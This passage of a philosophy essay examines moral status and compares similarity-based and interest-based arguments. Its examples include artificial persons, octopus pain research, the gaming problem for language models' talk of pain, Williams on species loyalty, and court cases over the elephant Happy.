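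A critic might object that the research can't be good for the machine, because everything leaves it cold. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find this objection paternalistic. They think we worry about people being left cold because we believe that individuals, not philosophers, have authority over what is good for them. They conclude that it would be inconsistent to overrule a being that can set and revise its own aims just because it isn't sentient. But overruling someone is paternalistic only if she has a good of her own to judge. If Bea is right that nothing can be good for an unconscious machine, she is not replacing its judgement about its own good with hers. So the charge of paternalism should persuade only people who already accept that the ability to set and revise aims is enough to give a being a good of its own.

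Rawls did not intend the two powers to explain all moral status, since they do not explain why animals matter. This leaves room for a position that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not take. A citizen might support equal legal rights for unconscious persons because they can cooperate fairly, while privately believing that only beings that can feel matter for their own sake.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current AI systems have the two moral powers, or that future systems will develop them spontaneously. They expect engineers would have to build in these powers deliberately, along with lasting memory and stable commitments. They also doubt that a system that ran for only a few minutes could be a person, though it could perhaps be sentient. If artificial persons did exist, they would not necessarily have the same rights as humans, because they would differ from us in, for example, what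 they need to continue existing.

### A survey of specialists

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about computers and subjective experience for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Most respondents doubted that computer systems could have welfare without subjective experience. The respondents included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 people working in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

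The median respondent thought it 90% likely that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, so the respondents' doubts do not seem to come from a low opinion of what computers could become. Most of them therefore share Bea's view that welfare requires experience, though they disagree with her about silicon.

The result is still weak evidence about whether the respondents are right. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that the sample probably includes too many people who consider the subject important. They also note that respondents' comments showed little familiarity with the philosophical literature on welfare without experience, so many may not have considered the best arguments for it. The question was also about welfare, not moral status in general. Someone who thinks that nothing can be good or bad for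 an unconscious machine could answer no and still agree with Howells-Whitaker and Lazar that such a machine could be a person.

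## Arguments from similarity compared with arguments from interests

Campaigners for animals, and some defenders of artificial beings, often argue that a being deserves protection because it is like us. Someone who says this about an elephant may mean that it would be inconsistent to protect ourselves and not her, that her resemblance to us is evidence that she has feelings we cannot observe, or that the resemblance itself makes her matter. Someone who thinks that only interests matter can agree that we should be consistent and can treat resemblance as evidence of feelings, but has to deny that resemblance itself makes the elephant matter.

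### Treating like cases alike

Schwitzgebel and Garza's main argument for the rights of artificial beings is a demand for consistency, which they call the No-Relevant-Difference Argument:

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, there must be a relevant difference between them that explains why.
2. There could be artificial beings that do not differ from humans in any relevant respect.

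It follows that there could be artificial beings that deserve about as much moral consideration as humans do.

The argument suggests what Schwitzgebel and Garza call the Difference Test. Anyone who gives one kind of being more consideration than another should be able to name a relevant difference between them, and someone who can't can be suspected of bias. Schwitzgebel and Garza take humans as the standard because more people agree that humans have rights than agree on why. Their conclusion is deliberately modest. If a critic objects that destroying an artificial mind is less serious than killing a person because the mind's owner can restore a copy, they reply that someone could make an artificial being as fragile and irreplaceable as a human.

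Carl answers the Difference Test by saying that Ann is made of flesh and her counterpart is not. This difference is real, and the test alone does not show that it is irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza need their psycho-social view to rule it out. They note that a Kantian would look for rational capacities and a utilitarian for the capacity for pleasure and pain. This choice affects who deserves what, because a pig differs greatly from Ann in its ability to reason but perhaps very little in its ability to suffer. Interests could also be the relevant similarity. If they are, the demand for consistency becomes Singer's principle of equal consideration, and no other resemblance between the two beings matters.

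The best-known consistency argument about animals is the argument from species overlap, also called the argument from marginal cases. (Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, traces the second name to a critic of animal rights, Jan Narveson, and considers it problematic.) Applied to pigs, it has three premises:

1. If pigs' lack of some ability justifies using them in painful experiments, then other things being equal it also justifies using humans who lack that ability.
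2. Some humans lack every ability that we might cite, such as speech or moral judgement.
3. Lacking such an ability does not justify using those humans in painful experiments.

It follows that lacking such an ability does not justify using pigs in them either.

But a person could also become consistent by treating the humans worse. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, finds both lines of thought in the work of the philosopher James Rachels. Rachels argued that if certain characteristics make it wrong to treat a human in some way, it is also wrong to treat an animal with those characteristics that way. He also rejected the view that the life of an infant with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal illness that destroys nerve cells, deserves more respect than that of an intelligent chimpanzee. McMahan observes that almost everyone disagrees with Rachels about this.

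We could be consistent either by treating the pigs better or by treating the humans worse. To choose between these, we need to know why experimenting on the humans is wrong. If it is wrong because they would suffer, experimenting on the pigs is wrong for the same reason. If it is wrong only because their families love them, that reason applies to a pet pig but not to a pig on a farm.

Some philosophers try to avoid the choice by saying that a severely impaired human still belongs to a kind whose typical members can reason. McMahan tests this reply with a case in which it would make someone worse off. Suppose that human beings are born with original sin and deserve Hell unless Jesus saves them, but God made one woman without it, and she has never heard of Jesus. If typical members of her kind determine how God should treat her, he should send her to Hell with the others. Most people would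 expect a just God to consider whether she herself was sinful. If so, the reply seems attractive mainly because we usually apply it to raise someone's status.

### A future like ours

In *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989), Don Marquis argues that killing is wrong because of what the victim loses. Killing an adult deprives her of the experiences, projects and friendships that would have made up the rest of her life, some of which she values now and others she would have come to value later. He says that most fetuses have "a future like ours", which sounds like an appeal to similarity, but his objection to abortion is that it deprives them of that future.

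In Marquis's argument that killing is wrong because it takes away a "future like ours", what matters is whether the victim has a future it would value. Human futures are the examples we know best. Marquis accepts that members of another species, perhaps on another planet, could have futures that make it wrong to kill them. His reasoning would make it wrong to kill an alien who would spend the next forty years delighting in changes in a magnetic field, which no human can feel. He also thinks that an incurably ill patient who faces nothing but pain, and wants to die, does not lose a valuable future if someone kills him, even though that patient may resemble us in species, intelligence and upbringing.

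Marquis's argument is therefore closer to an argument from interests, though it counts what a being would come to value as well as what it values now. This makes Peter McInerney's objection that the fetus has only a weak psychological connection to the later person relevant. The objection would not apply to an argument from similarity, because a weak connection to its own future does not make the fetus less similar to other humans at the same stage.

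### Inferring a mind from a resemblance

Even if we know that pain matters, we still have to find out which beings feel it. Singer pointed out in The New York Review of Books that nobody observes another being's pain, whether by watching the being writhe or by recording its nerve activity. We infer pain in other people from outward signs, and mammals and birds show nearly all the same signs.

John Stuart Mill described this inference in the nineteenth century. When I burn my hand, I feel pain, which makes me cry out. When someone else burns her hand, I observe only the burn and the cry, and I infer that she feels pain as I do. Critics object that this generalises from a single case, like opening one of a million boxes and concluding that they all have the same contents. A better version of the argument is based on what would explain the resemblance. Other people have the same kind of nervous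 system as I do because we inherited it from common ancestors. Nobody has a good explanation for why pain would cause my cry but something quite different would cause theirs.

The same reasoning strongly supports the belief that other mammals feel pain. A dog with a broken leg whimpers, keeps its weight off the leg and becomes calmer when a vet gives it morphine. Dogs also share many of the brain structures involved in human pain. Since dogs and humans inherited these structures from the same ancestors, their similar behaviour probably has similar causes.

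The inference is weaker for octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved large brains separately, and most of their nerve cells are in their arms. We therefore cannot learn much by looking for human brain structures in an octopus, and have to rely more on behaviour that a simple reflex would not explain.

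In an experiment published in 2021, Robyn Crook injected dilute acid into one arm of some octopuses. They later avoided the chamber where they had been after the injection, even if they had preferred it before, and groomed the injured spot with their beaks. When Crook gave injured octopuses a local anaesthetic, they came to prefer the chamber where they had experienced its effects, while uninjured octopuses did not. The simplest explanation is that the acid felt bad and the anaesthetic brought relief. This is good evidence of pain, but it is less conclusive than the evidence about dogs, because we know less about whether an octopus's nervous system produces feelings at all.

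Resemblance is a much worse guide to systems trained on human writing, because of what Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the gaming problem in *What Has Feelings?* (2023). People have written an enormous amount about their pains, fears and hopes, and a language model learns to produce similar text. It can therefore describe pain convincingly without trying to deceive anyone, whether or not it feels any pain.

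When an octopus tends its wounds as we do, pain is a plausible explanation, because the octopus didn't learn the behavior from descriptions of injured people. A language model's training on human writing already explains why it talks as we do, so its talk of pain gives us little reason to believe that it is in pain, though this doesn't show that it feels nothing. Birch has suggested looking for evidence in how a system processes information, which it could not simply have copied from human writing.

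Much cruder resemblances easily mislead people. Schwitzgebel describes watching ASIMO, a small walking robot with big dark eyes, perform at Disneyland. By the end of the show, he would have been very reluctant to shoot it but might have enjoyed shooting his faulty laptop, though he assumes neither can feel anything. People may also overlook a real mind in an ugly metal box. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore recommend designing artificial beings so that people's emotional reactions match the beings' moral status.

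Ann's counterpart talks like a human too, but the gaming problem is less serious in her case. The surgeons reproduced the processes in Ann's brain that cause her to say she is in pain, rather than just training a machine on what she says, so the counterpart's behaviour has similar causes to Ann's. Bea thinks this similarity is not enough, because experience also requires something about living cells that the counterpart lacks. To decide whether Bea is right, we need to know more about what produces experience. Listing more similarities between Ann and the counterpart will not help unless we know which ones matter.

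### Loyalty to human beings

Some philosophers think that belonging to our species matters morally, and not only as evidence of a mind. Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, argues that someone's being human can be a good reason to help her. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how well they can reason. Williams finds it unsurprising that human beings matter more to us, but he does not claim that they matter more from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks there is no such point of view.

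Critics reply that "she's human" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams points out that when racists had to defend themselves, they usually resorted to false claims about other people's intelligence or character. Someone who rescues a human being because she is human relies on no such claim. Williams admits this difference doesn't prove that favoring humans isn't a prejudice, so he also challenges his critics to justify their alternatives. Singer, for example, thinks killing is more serious when the victim is self-aware. If self-awareness counts because we value it, Williams says, we value being human as well. If it counts because a universe containing it is better, the critic is again relying on a cosmic point of view, which Williams thinks doesn't exist.

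A utilitarian can answer that suffering ultimately counts. To explain why we should care equally about everyone's suffering, some utilitarians imagine an impartial observer who is aware of all of it. Williams replies that anyone who took in all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and would want to destroy the planet. He thinks we should extend our sympathy to animals as part of a humane outlook, not by trying to see things as this observer would. His reply shows that nobody could live with the observer's awareness, but not that a pig's pain is less important than a similar human pain, since a judge can treat two strangers equally without feeling what either of them feels.

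Williams ends with a story about benevolent aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies. They offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people want to cooperate, and others resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters are appealing to loyalty to their species, and that we already rely on the same loyalty whenever we favour human beings because they are human.

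However, the resisters also have interests at stake, because they would lose a way of life they value. Suppose half the people in the threatened society are artificial beings like Ann's counterpart, who grew up in it and love it just as much. Few resisters would think these neighbours had less right to refuse the aliens' offer. If so, we can explain the resisters' right to refuse without appealing to species loyalty, though such loyalty may explain why some of them would choose that slogan.

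In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams while accepting that the arguments against factory farming are convincing. He thinks the claim that being human matters leaves open when it matters and how much. He answers Julian Savulescu, who argues that people can base moral status on sentience without believing that the universe cares about it, because they can appeal to the badness of suffering. Grau thinks this appeal depends on external reasons, which Williams rejected. The disagreement about species is therefore partly a disagreement about reasons. If suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it, whatever they care about, a critic of Williams can explain why it counts without appealing to human values. If all reasons are internal, concern for suffering depends on what people care about, just as loyalty to humans does.

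### Whom species ties bind

Robert Nozick made a similar suggestion in a 1983 review of Tom Regan's book on animal rights. As Milburn reports, he wondered whether being human might "command special respect only from other humans", because members of any species may give one another extra weight. Milburn considers Nozick's arguments poor and says Nozick recognised their weakness. Nozick had nonetheless argued in 1974 that Americans should not eat animals. He excused the lack of a theory about why species matters by saying that nobody had spent much time trying to produce one. In 2003 Singer answered in The New York Review of Books that many people had since spent a lot of time trying, without finding a plausible theory.

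McMahan objects that even if species ties give humans a reason to protect a severely impaired human, they give Martians none, so these ties cannot be the basis of her moral status. Martians may still have an indirect reason to protect her, because other humans care about her, but they would have the same kind of reason to protect someone's pet.

McMahan also doubts that species ties matter much even among humans. Parents have a close, personal relation to their children, and people who share a culture may share values, but sharing a species is a purely biological relation, like sharing a race. One might defend species loyalty because it encourages people to look after severely impaired humans. McMahan replies that it also encourages them to ignore the interests of animals, and that the animals who suffer as a result far outnumber the impaired humans who benefit.

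Other relationships are closer but have the same limitation. Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. This would protect every child, including the most severely impaired, and it explains well why parents have special duties. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is unclear how a special relationship could give reasons to agents outside it. Kittay could say that everyone should respect the bond between a mother and her child. A stranger would then have a reason to protect the child, but Kittay would need to explain why the stranger should do so for the child's sake and not just for the mother's.

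Williams can accept much of this, because he does not say that Martians must share our loyalty. He would then be explaining why humans may do more for one another, as a father may do more for his own child. Someone who bases moral status on interests can accept some such partiality. But she has to reject the idea that a being outside the group does not matter for its own sake.

### Animals with minds like ours

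The lawyer Steven Wise based his case for animal rights on similarity of mind rather than shared species. In *Drawing the Line* (2002), he argued that an animal should have basic legal rights if it has what he called practical autonomy, meaning that it has desires, can intentionally try to satisfy them and has some sense of itself. He graded various animals on a scale from 0 to 1, with humans at the top.

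Martha Nussbaum calls the argument from similarity the "So Like Us" approach and criticises it in *Justice for Animals* (2023). She argues that it ranks animals by how closely they resemble humans, as if human abilities were the measure of a good life. Many birds find their way by sensing the earth's magnetic field, which we cannot do, but the ranking gives them no credit for it. The approach also does little for the many animals that can suffer but whose thinking is not much like ours. On Nussbaum's own view, every sentient animal has a claim to the opportunity to live the kind of life characteristic of its species. An elephant needs company and room to roam because these are important in an elephant's life, whether or not they are important in ours. The elephant has this claim because it is sentient, and Nussbaum refers to its species to work out what would be good for it.

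Gary Francione, a law professor, criticises what he calls the theory of "similar minds". He thinks that sentience is enough to give an animal a right not to be property. If animals have to resemble us to get rights, he argues, people can always demand a closer resemblance. If an ape learns signs, they can object that it lacks grammar, and if it learns some grammar, they can point to something else it lacks. He also questions why these abilities should matter. Nobody thinks that a less intelligent person has a weaker right not to be forced to donate organs, even though it may be reasonable to consider intelligence in university admissions.

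Wise could answer that he was trying to persuade judges, who already protect human autonomy and might feel obliged to protect it in an animal too. He would then be demanding that the law be consistent, which he could do without believing that animals matter because they resemble humans. But his argument still depends on the claim that the law protects human liberty because humans are autonomous, a claim that courts have refused to accept.

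### The elephant cases

Wise founded the Nonhuman Rights Project, which went to court on behalf of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. In 2005 Happy had repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in a mirror, which many scientists regard as evidence of self-awareness. The project asked for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that people use to challenge unlawful detention. New York's highest court refused by five votes to two in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022).

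In Happy's case, the majority called elephants "intelligent beings deserving of proper care and compassion" (New York Appellate Digest, 2022) but held that the writ of habeas corpus protects only human beings. The New York Law Journal's *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* (2022) explains that this rule excludes animals however intelligent they are. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bronx Zoo elephant named Happy isn't a person, court rules* (2022), the majority also shared the zoo's concern that a different decision would encourage more lawsuits on behalf of pets and farm animals.

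The two dissenting judges, Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera, thought an autonomous animal with Happy's cognitive abilities should be able to use the writ. E&E News reports that Wilson pointed out that opponents of slavery had used the writ to challenge the detention of enslaved people, whom the law then treated as property. Rivera called Happy's captivity "an affront to a civilized society".

In January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court reached the same result as the New York majority in a case about five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. It decided unanimously that the state's habeas law covers only persons, and that an elephant is not a person, however sophisticated its mind or social life. It added that the decision did not depend on how highly the judges regarded the elephants.

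Courts had considered the argument from species overlap before. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused a similar request for a chimpanzee named Tommy because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. The judges acknowledged that some humans can't either, but replied that human beings collectively can. Their reply is the legal version of the claim that an individual's status depends on what is typical of its kind. McMahan's story about original sin is an objection to that reply as a moral claim, but as a rule about who can use a particular legal procedure, it may have other justifications, such as being easy to apply.

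These decisions only partly support Francione's prediction. The judges held that no amount of intelligence would be enough, so they did not ask for evidence that Happy was more intelligent. An argument based only on her capacity to suffer would have failed for the same reason, and Nussbaum's brief supporting Happy, which used her own approach, did not change the result. The courts were also deciding who could use a writ, not who matters morally. Someone could agree with both decisions and still think a zoo wrongs an elephant by keeping her in a small enclosure.

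A lawyer could also drop the comparison with human minds. *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach* (2026) proposes giving animals legal rights based on their species rather than their individual abilities. It objects that theories based on sentience leave some humans without protection. Under such a law, Happy would have rights because she is an elephant, without having to take a mirror test. But legislators would still have to decide which species should have rights, and they could hardly do so without considering what members of those species typically feel and want.

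### An octopus and a robot in a fire

Suppose a building is on fire and a rescuer has time to save either an octopus in a small tank or a robot with a face like Ann's, but not both. We can assume that the octopus feels pain and wants to escape the heat. The robot feels and wants nothing, but its makers programmed it to scream that it is dying whenever it gets too hot.

If moral status depends on interests, the rescuer should save the octopus. She may have some reason to save the robot because it is expensive or its owner is fond of it, but none to save it for its own sake. She can't decide by consistency alone, because she must first decide which resemblances are relevant. If she would save a dog from the fire because it was suffering, she needs a reason to treat an octopus's suffering differently. If she thinks the relevant resemblance is a human face, she can consistently save the robot.

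A rescuer who uses resemblance only as evidence might also choose the robot, because it screams and the octopus is silent. But if someone explained how the robot worked, she would realise her mistake and go back for the octopus. On Wise's scale, the robot should score nothing despite its face, because it has no desires and no sense of itself. The octopus would score higher, but a chimpanzee suffering just as much would have a stronger claim to legal rights. Loyalty to humans favours neither the robot nor the octopus, though Williams thinks that humane people extend their sympathy to animals.

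The answers change if we replace the robot with an anencephalic infant. Because the infant is human, a human rescuer guided by species loyalty should now save her. On Feinberg's and Singer's accounts, she has no interests, and only the octopus would be worse off if left behind. Most people would still save the infant. Someone who bases moral status on interests can agree with them if the rescuer acts for the sake of the infant's parents, who may desperately want to hold their daughter before she dies. That reason would also apply to a Martian rescuer, but it would not apply if the infant had no family and nobody else cared what happened to her.
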